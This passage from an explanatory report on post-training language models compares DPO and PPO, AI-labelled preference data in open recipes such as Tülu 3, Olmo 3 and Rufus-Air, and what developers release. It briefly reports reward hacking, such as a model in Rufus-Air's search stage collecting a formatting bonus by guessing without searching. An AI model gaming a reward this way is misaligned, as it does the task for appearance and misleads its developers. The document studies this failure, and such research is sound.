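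Work from 2026 has looked at how the amount of data limits the safe amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the rule that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. A developer should therefore let the policy move further from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of M grows. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by just 12%.

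The test of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in direct proportion to M fitted far worse, at 57.1%. The smallest dataset covered only 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the benefit of larger datasets may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The test used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

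The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that this can backfire. The policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, these answers dominate the next round of training data, and the new reward model may repeat the mistake with more confidence. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's actual preferences. They propose training the policy with a penalty that accounts for its effect on the next reward model, and report that this helped a model with about a billion parameters. Their proof assumes that the reward model has a single best solution, which large neural networks generally don't have, so it shows that the feedback loop is possible but not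 how common it is.

### Preference tuning without reinforcement learning

DPO starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which reweights the reference model's probabilities:

p_tuned(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers a probability of 20% and the other 80%. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 0.5, tuning raises the better answer's probability to about 65%.

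A developer can't usually calculate this directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues got round the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(p_tuned(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. In the example, the first term is 0.59 for the better answer and −0.41 for the other, and the difference is 1, as it should be. The change in a model's probabilities therefore implies a reward for every answer. Rafailov and colleagues put this implied reward into the ordinary loss for training a reward model:

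loss = −log sigmoid(β log(p_tuned(winner) / p_ref(winner)) − β log(p_tuned(loser) / p_ref(loser)))

All four probabilities depend on the prompt. The training program calculates them for each stored pair and adjusts the tuned model to reduce the loss, without sampling any answers. The two models start out identical, so the initial loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly then change it more than pairs it already ranks correctly.

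DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers compare, so it can fall even if the winner becomes less likely, provided the loser's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody judged. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three answers. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and the third 0%, and in the only comparison the first beats the second. DPO reaches its lowest possible loss with 10% on the first answer, 0% on the second and 90% on the third. PPO can't reach these probabilities because its KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so PPO's protection is weaker in practice, but it still samples the new answers during training and penalises them.

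DPO can over-optimise too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that win rates judged by GPT-4 follow the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Does DPO match PPO?

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did slightly better than PPO. On the Reddit summaries, with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' Reddit summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

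The simplest test in the DPO paper suggests that its PPO runs could have been optimised better. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly. Both methods have the same objective, and PPO had the true reward in that case, so its lower result must have come from the optimisation rather than from errors in a reward model.

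Xu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with the tuned version of PPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them. This raised DPO's score from a separate reward model from 0.611 to 0.678, compared with 0.718 for PPO. Training on new answers closed about three fifths of the gap, which suggests that much of PPO's lead came from learning on its own output.

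The gap was much wider on code, where test results supplied the reward for PPO and labelled the preference pairs for DPO. On CodeContest, the 34-billion-parameter model could submit 10 programs chosen from 1,000. It solved 22.4% of problems after PPO, 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, the model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. The zero looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of DPO, so it is weak evidence about how DPO would perform with other settings.

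PPO was usually the best of the methods Xu and colleagues tried, and by a wide margin on the hardest task. They say it was best in every case, but their results show that supervised fine-tuning alone was marginally better for the smallest coding model, and that iterative DPO was slightly ahead on a safety test, though its answers were less helpful.

Newer methods combine parts of both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a pair for the DPO loss. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this needs about 140 GB of memory, the same as GRPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has a less noisy training signal than PPO or GRPO, but a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

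Whether training on fresh samples works better than DPO is still unsettled. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) says only that it "may at times" do better, and proposes an offline method meant to avoid some of DPO's faults. It also notes that many variants of DPO add another setting to tune, which loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. On present evidence, DPO is a reasonable choice for a small team with a good set of comparisons, while PPO or another method that learns from fresh answers is worth the extra effort when the task is hard and the reward is reliable.

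### What better software has and hasn't fixed

A team no longer has to write all this from scratch. Huang and colleagues published their code, trained models and logs, and popular libraries implement DPO. Software can also spread the networks over many GPUs, so the memory limit now depends mostly on how many GPUs a team can afford.

But PPO training can fail even when the code works. Xu and colleagues built their PPO on DeepSpeed-Chat, a public package, and the basic version still halved their model's score on the easier coding problems. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public 6-billion-parameter model that the makers of trlX had trained with PPO on Anthropic's comparisons. They couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat a base model less than half its size.

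Missing settings are a problem even for well-documented work. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's paper, data, code and one of its trained models, but still had to guess how OpenAI had reused 116,722 posts to make a million training examples and what score it gave to unfinished summaries. The starting weights of the reward model's last layer also differed between the paper and the code.

It is also hard to tell whether a reproduction has succeeded. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time with one prompt and 54% with another that also asked which summary was more concise. Changing the prompt reversed the winner and moved the result by 7 points, more than the 4-point difference between DPO and PPO in the main test. People chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time but agreed with one another on only 65% of the judgements. Length can also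 mislead judges. GPT-3.5 favoured longer summaries, and PPO's summaries in the reproduction were longer than those from supervised fine-tuning, although PPO still won when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

The starting checkpoint may matter as much as the algorithm. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF needs a strong starting point to be effective, and Xu and colleagues found that the starting point had a large effect on DPO. When they ran DPO on a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, 55.4% of its answers were safe. When they first fine-tuned this model on safe answers from the preference dataset, 71.8% were safe after DPO. PPO reached more than 99% from either start. A developer who publishes the data, code and settings for DPO but not the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint may therefore be omitting something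 that changes the result by 16 percentage points.

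## Can AI feedback and open recipes replace the missing human data?

AI feedback and open recipes can replace the missing human data for most purposes, provided the developer is willing to rely on other companies' models. Open recipes now produce tuned models that match or beat the base model developer's own tuned version on most tests. They need no new human comparisons because language models write and judge the answers. Many of those language models learned from human preferences that their developers never published, so the missing data still contributes indirectly. The approach works better for maths, code and following precise instructions than for creative writing, where quality is a matter of taste.

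### Letting a model do the labelling

AI feedback keeps the steps of human labelling but puts a language model in the labeller's place.

1. The developer collects prompts, often from public conversations with chatbots.
2. Several models answer each prompt, so that the answers differ in quality.
3. A judge, usually a stronger model, reads each answer alongside written criteria and gives it a score.
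4. A program takes the highest-scoring answer as the winner and a lower-scoring one as the loser.

Preference pairs labelled by an AI judge have the same form as human ones, so a developer can use them for DPO or to train a reward model without changing anything else. If the judging criteria are wrong, the developer can rewrite them and run the judge again without waiting for a vendor.

UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, was the first widely used dataset of this kind. They collected about 64,000 prompts, took answers to each from four models, and had GPT-4 score the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Later that year Hugging Face built Zephyr by fine-tuning the base model Mistral 7B on conversations written by ChatGPT, then running DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs. Zephyr scored higher than Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench with a tenth of the parameters.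 But GPT-4 also scores the answers on MT-Bench, so Zephyr was evaluated by the same model whose preferences it had been trained on.

Zephyr showed that a group with no labelling budget could do preference tuning. However, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) write in *Tülu 3* that Zephyr and their own earlier Tülu 2 did well on some chat tests but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions.

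### Tülu 3 and $10,000 of labels

With Tülu 3, released in November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI tried to close that gap and publish everything needed to repeat the work. At the time, no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. The recipe starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applies supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

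*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) describes how the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was made. Strong models, including tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The Tülu 3 team also included answers from its own SFT checkpoint, which made part of the data on-policy. The GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000, or under 4 cents per prompt. Human labels at $1 to $10 each would have cost between $271,000 and $2.7 million.

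Meta had tuned the same base models with its own unpublished preference data, so its versions are a natural comparison.

| | Tülu 3 8B | Meta's 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Meta's 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 34.5 | 24.2 | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| Average of the other 10 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 |

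Tülu 3 is ahead at both sizes, almost entirely because of its chat and safety scores. On the other ten tests, the two teams' models score about the same, with Meta's slightly ahead at the larger size. This is still a strong result for the open recipe, since developers buy human preferences mainly to improve chat and safety. However, Lambert and colleagues chose the tests and used them to guide development. They kept a second set unseen until the end, but it contains no safety test.

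For the largest Tülu model, with 405 billion parameters, DPO on the AI-labelled pairs raised the average score over ten tests from 77.5 to 79.6. About nine tenths of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 30.4 to 49.8, so the AI labels mostly made the answers more appealing to a judge. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO. It then rose to 67.3 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which used no judge.

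Publishing the data has let other groups test and reuse it. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on Tülu 3's 940,000 example answers and, separately, on SmolTalk, an open set of about 1.1 million. The model's average over 14 tests rose from 41.7 to 50.3 with Tülu 3 and 51.4 with SmolTalk. They then combined the best examples from both into a set 14% smaller than Tülu 3's, which did about as well or better on important tests. They also found clear gaps in Tülu 3, where about 95% of examples are in English and about 95% contain only a single exchange.

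Even groups with very small budgets can use this data. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, pretrained a 2-billion-parameter base model for less than $6,900 in computing, then fine-tuned versions of it on Tülu 3 data to see how the order of the pretraining text affected the tuned model. A university group can now run that whole experiment without asking a company for anything, although it did not include preference tuning.

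### Preference pairs from weaker models

Tülu 3 still relies on models much stronger than the one being trained. Geng and colleagues tested whether that was necessary. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint but replaced the answers and labels. The tuned version of Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as good as the checkpoint, wrote every preferred answer, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better without having anyone judge the pairs, and this matched GPT-4o's preference 80.5% of the time. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation used to generate Tülu 3's.

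| Training | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint only | 57.2 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| DPO, Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 |

A lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that the cheap pairs are better, but the $10,000 of labels gave no clear benefit on these tests. The method also worked from a different starting point, the SFT checkpoint of the institute's OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 against 54.8 for the original preference data.

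DPO can improve a model using answers worse than its own, because it learns from the difference between two answers instead of imitating one. Geng and colleagues showed this with UltraFeedback, after removing all answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Fine-tuning Meta's tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama on the preferred answer in each remaining pair cut its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, because it learned to copy answers worse than its own. Training the original model with DPO on the same pairs raised its average from 63.9 to 64.5.

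They also prove a simple version of the idea for a linear classifier, which sorts points into two classes. Think of the correct classifier as a direction in space, and let α be the cosine of the angle between it and any other classifier's direction. Then

accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

Suppose the student has an α of 0.6 and two teachers have 0.4 and 0.2, so they are right about 70%, 63% and 56% of the time. Training the student to imitate either teacher would pull it towards a worse classifier. Training it to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's moves it along the difference between the two teachers, which has a component of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the correct direction. This training also moves the student in the direction of the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors. A moderate amount of training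 therefore helps, though too much would teach the student the teachers' errors.

Language models are far more complicated than this, and not every quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers improves them. Results improved until the preferred answer was on average about 0.55 points better on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the Tülu checkpoint to prefer answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both answers in each pair were much better than the checkpoint's own, and DPO reduced the probability of both.

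The experiment removes strong models from the preference stage only. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had already learned from answers by people and GPT-4o, and the small Qwen models had already been through post-training that Alibaba has not fully disclosed.

### Olmo 3 publishes every stage

Tülu 3 also depends on a base model whose training data Meta has not released. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built the base models as well, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and released the data and weights at each stage.

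| Stage | Published data | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix, about 6 trillion tokens | Intermediate and final checkpoints |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens | Intermediate and final checkpoints |
| Training on long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | Intermediate and final checkpoints |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci SFT sets | Stage checkpoint |
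| Preference tuning (DPO) | Dolci DPO sets | Stage checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci RL sets | Final model |

The last three rows each have two versions, one for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and one for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The release also contains the code, evaluation tools and training logs. A separate line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Researchers can now follow a single property through post-training, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does using checkpoints from each stage of Olmo 3 and two other open families.

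The preference data follows the delta learning study. For Instruct, the team added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths so that DPO would favour short answers. The length adjustment was a sensible precaution because AI-made pairs tend to favour long answers. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and reasoning traces, but it is public, so researchers can check what the base model saw.

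Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, during which the team ran each stage several times with different settings. If post-training used the whole cluster throughout, it cost about $440,000, slightly less than Lambert's estimate for one small contract of human preference data. This excludes the cost of the research that led to the recipe.

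The team later continued the reinforcement learning and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. It beats Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, by 78.1 to 70.9 on the 2025 AIME competition and by 68.1 to 37.3 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Qwen 3 wins by 67.3 to 57.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 75.6 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Alibaba pretrained Qwen 3 on roughly six times as many tokens, so the science gap is probably due more to pretraining than to preferences.

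### Rufus-Air uses no new human labels

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon started from a larger open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. They did not commission human labels or train their own teacher model. Their recipe has eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint.

| Stage | Where the training signal comes from | Change on one target test |
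|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 million examples from 17 public datasets | Not measured against the base model |
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | Science questions (GPQA): 68.2 to 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests that run the code | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Following instructions | Programs, and a model where no program can check | IFBench: 63.8 to 77.8 |
| General tool use | The final state of a simulated database | Retail service (Tau2): 74.0 to 83.8 |
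| Software tasks | Test suites | SWE-bench Verified: 65.6 to 67.8 |
| Web search | A model that compares the answer with a known one | BrowseComp: 34.2 to 37.2 |
| RLHF | An open reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2): 38.6 to 53.0 |

Programs provide most of the training signal in the middle stages, so the recipe copes with the lack of human data largely by needing fewer preferences. The team put the rewards that a model can most easily exploit near the end, so that it has less time to exploit them. In the search stage, the team first gave a small bonus for finishing with a properly formatted answer, but removed it after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

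Supervised fine-tuning was the largest expense the team could account for. It ran for about 13 days on 64 machines with eight H200 GPUs each, or roughly 832 machine-days. That is about 160,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $320,000 at the $2 hourly rate used for Olmo 3. Much of this turned out to be unnecessary, because scores levelled off during the first of three passes through the data, and one pass takes about 280 machine-days. The reinforcement learning stages used 8 to 32 machines, so the recipe is cheap for a company but still too expensive for most university groups.

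The last stage uses 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, without the human labels, and scores answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that anyone can download. A penalty discourages long answers. This stage still relies on human judgement, because Skywork's annotators labelled some of the data used to build the reward model.

Chang and colleagues report three failures in choosing these prompts:

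- The unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions. The team then dropped prompts whose stored answers were missing, empty or otherwise broken.
- NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 prompts are more varied, but the reward model had trouble scoring answers to them. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complicated instructions or tool use didn't work either, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met every condition.

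The team therefore settled on the oldest and simplest of the three public prompt sets it considered. This suggests that a shortage of preference data isn't the only obstacle. Plenty of free prompts exist, but an open reward model with 8 billion parameters can't correctly score answers to the harder ones, and training on its mistakes makes the model being trained worse.

### Three teams tune the same base model

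Two other organisations had already post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Its developer released GLM-4.5-Air, and Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3. Chang and colleagues tested all three models with the same software and settings. All three share the same pretraining, so it can't explain the differences in their results.

| Test | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air (the vendor's) | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
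| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| Instructions over several turns (Multi-challenge) | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Hard user requests (Arena-Hard v2) | 89.1 | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 86.7 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
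| Telecoms customer service (Tau2) | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 37.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 |

Rufus-Air beat the vendor's version on 19 of the 20 tests in the full comparison and beat INTELLECT-3 on all 20. Its lead in maths is not meaningful, because AIME has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. Its leads in instruction following, customer service and search are too large to dismiss as a difference of a few problems.

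There are good reasons to discount some of them, though. Chang and colleagues tested their own model, and for general tool use and software tasks they used the software in which Rufus-Air had trained, which may suit it better than its rivals. In the customer service tests, a language model plays the customer, and the choice of that model can change a score by up to 23.7 points, though this is much less than the 60-point lead on telecoms. Rufus-Air's team could also use datasets from 2026, while the vendor's version dates from 2025. The comparison therefore shows that open materials can now outdo a vendor's post-training from the year before, but an independent rerun would make the case much stronger.

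Creative writing is the only test the vendor won, and the one where preferences matter most. Before RLHF, Rufus-Air scored 38.6, nearly 22 points behind the vendor. RLHF with the open reward model closed about two thirds of that gap. The vendor may have had better preference data for writing, or it may have stopped its other training before that training damaged the prose. Chang and colleagues say they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

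### What a model judge passes on

A model judge is not obviously noisier than a person. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, not far below the rate at which annotators agree with one another. But different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large dataset. A single model judge can repeat the same mistake across 271,000 judgments, and a model trained on them will learn that mistake as a preference.

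Geng and colleagues found that DPO can greatly amplify a small difference between preferred and rejected answers. Llama 3.2 3B normally put about 6 bold headings in an answer. They trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model then wrote 81 headings per answer on average, turning almost every word into one. Fine-tuning it to imitate the preferred answers instead gave an average of 4.4. Real preference data varies in many ways at once, so the effect will usually be weaker, but a judge with a slight preference for headings could still produce a model that overuses them.

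Longer answers are a common result of AI feedback. In the instruction-following stage of Rufus-Air, the judge at first also gave credit for desirable but optional content. The model began writing long, repetitive answers aimed at earning as much credit as possible, so the team went back to checking only for required content.

The delta learning results count against attributing Tülu 3's large gain on AlpacaEval 2 to its use of GPT-4o to label training pairs, even though a GPT-4 model judges that test. Training on pairs from the two small Qwen models, with no GPT-4o labels, gave a score of 36.1, compared with 32.8 for Tülu 3's data. Both kinds of pair may teach a style that GPT-4 rates highly, but GPT-4o labels aren't needed to teach it.

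### Does imitation copy ability or only style?

Open recipes also depend on other models for the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. The best-known warning about this is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), which tested open base models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers at first rated the results as comparable with ChatGPT, but the models had improved little or not at all on tests that the imitation data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. The paper concluded that open developers should work on better base models.

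Newer evidence shows that imitation can transfer substantial ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on answers from its reasoning model R1, including the reasoning that led to them. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, this model scored 70.3 on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B scored 15.7. On AlpacaEval 2, however, DeepSeek's model scored 26.2 and Alibaba's 81.9. This is nearly the opposite of the 2023 result, since the model gained the ability and lost the appealing style. On PopQA, which tests obscure facts, DeepSeek's model scored 26.7 and Alibaba's 28.0, so the 2023 warning about knowledge still seems right.

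Rufus-Air's first stage gives similar evidence. After supervised fine-tuning alone, mostly on other models' outputs, it scored 90.8 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.2 for the vendor's finished model, and was also better at following precise instructions. It trailed by almost 6 points on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. The team searched the training data for test questions and removed suspicious examples, but says such searches can't catch everything.

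The difference is probably the data. The early imitators copied short answers to general questions, which show little of how ChatGPT reached them. Rufus-Air trained on 27 billion tokens, nearly a third of them from maths examples with long worked solutions. Base models are also much better than in 2023, so they have more ability for imitation to bring out.

Fine-tuning on another model's answers still works best when that model is stronger. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on answers from Qwen models of different sizes, the checkpoint improved only if the Qwen model was stronger, and improved more as the gap grew. DPO on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model helped more than fine-tuning on answers from a 72-billion-parameter one. An open developer therefore has less need of a stronger model for preference data than for example answers.

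### Whose outputs, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to label answers and to write some of the prompts. It is unclear whether a free model from a non-profit institute counts as competing under OpenAI's terms. A company selling a chatbot would have a weaker argument that it does not compete. People who only download the finished dataset may never have accepted those terms, but a cautious legal department could still forbid its use.

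Rufus-Air mostly avoids the problem by using open-weight models. The answers in its datasets come from DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, among others. Sixteen of the 17 datasets are licensed for commercial use. The exception, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, is licensed for research only, even though the model that generated it has a permissive licence. A company that wanted to sell a model built with this recipe would have to replace that dataset or get permission.

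A permissive licence on a dataset doesn't resolve questions about where its contents came from. One of the sixteen datasets derives from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Rufus-Air lists such sources but says the licence terms were simply copied from each dataset's page.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. These are claims by competitors, and they don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. If the claims are true of the models that generated Rufus-Air's training data, some of that data comes indirectly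 from closed models whose owners never agreed to this use.

Stricter enforcement would not affect datasets already downloaded. It could make new ones harder to produce, especially if closed developers hide more of their models' reasoning or open-weight developers stop releasing strong models. Preference pairs would be the easiest to replace, since small models can make them. Example answers for harder tasks would be more difficult to replace because they still depend on a teacher that can solve the task.

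## What do developers release now, and why do they hold parts back?

All the leading open-weight developers now publish tuned models, usually together with the base model. A few withhold some or all of their base models, which reverses the early pattern of releasing base models without tuned versions. Most developers withhold the preference data and the code needed to repeat the training. They rarely explain why, so many of the explanations below are inferences from their business interests and the law.

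### What is in a release

In this table, "no" means the developer doesn't appear to have published that part. "Training code" means code for repeating the training. Code that only runs the finished model doesn't count.

| Release | Base weights | Tuned weights | Stage checkpoints | Preference data | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | All but two sizes | Yes | No | No | No |
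| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba, 2026) | Some sizes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Yes, as V3-Base | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai, 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral, 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA, 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | In part | In part |
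| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion, are the two most open releases and also among the smaller ones. The Swiss public institutions behind Apertus are similarly open about its pretraining, and have published its training code and checkpoints as well as its base and tuned weights.

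The gpt-oss models are the clearest reversal of the early pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, trained with supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning, and offers code for running them. But OpenAI did not release the base models, as Turing Post noted. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, published a reworked version of the smaller model that continues text as a base model would, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely it resembles the original base model without having that model for comparison.

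Alibaba's Qwen team is less consistent. In its 2025 announcement, Qwen offered the tuned Qwen3 models "along with their pre-trained counterparts". But Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025) pointed out that Qwen had not released base versions of the 32-billion-parameter model or the larger of the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These were the largest models of their types. Users opened six threads on the 32-billion-parameter model's Hugging Face page asking for the base version.

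Alibaba still used the unreleased Qwen3-32B-Base in its publicity, later saying that the base version of another model, Qwen3-Next, outperformed it at a tenth of the training cost. In the Hugging Face discussion *No base model*, ricardo-rei asked whether Alibaba would release the Qwen3-Next base, and another user replied that it was nowhere to be found. Outsiders couldn't check Alibaba's comparison because it had released neither base model.

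In 2026 Alibaba released a 35-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3.5, which the Qwen team recommends for fine-tuning and research rather than conversation. Users still couldn't find the 27-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3.5 when wping posted *Base model, PLEASE!!!*, which asked for the base version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

Microsoft had already released Phi-3 without its base model in 2024. When mrfakename asked for the base model in the discussion *Base model*, the reply was that no release was expected, at least in the coming weeks. A follow-up question asking why got no answer. Another user wanted the base model to adapt it to a new language, and a third complained that the alternative was to train a new assistant on top of Microsoft's.

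The missing models matter most to people who want to do their own post-training. In *2025 Open Models Year in Review*, Brand and Lambert (2025) argue that developers have neglected this group since Meta's Llama line declined and Qwen began to withhold some base models. They think Olmo 3, made by the institute where Lambert works, partly fills the gap because its dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, are easier to fine-tune.

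### Counting openness

A hand-picked table is a weak basis for saying whether openness is rising or falling. Several groups have counted more systematically, but none measures well how much preference data developers publish.

*Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) was the first count of what developers release. It graded 15 alternatives to ChatGPT as open, partly open or closed on each of 13 features, such as source code, training data, weights and licence. Most of the projects shared their source code, but at most half shared the data from the RLHF stage. Even that probably overstates how much preference data was public, because the category seems to have included example answers too. One of the two top-ranked projects was built on BLOOMZ, which was tuned without preferences, and its sister model mT0.

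Many of the small projects couldn't document their base models' training data because they had downloaded those models from somebody else. Several others were little more than an interface to a closed model.

The survey's successor, the European Open Source AI Index, has 14 criteria and scores the base model and the tuned model separately. This should make withheld base models easy to spot, but when there is no clear distinction between the two, the index copies the tuned model's entry into the base model's. Its *GPT OSS* entry gives the same download page for both sets of weights, so a reader could easily think, wrongly, that OpenAI had released the base model.

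The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies rather than individual releases. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and covered a somewhat different list of companies, which may explain part of the fall. IBM, which makes the open-weight Granite models, scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal and still sell AI services.

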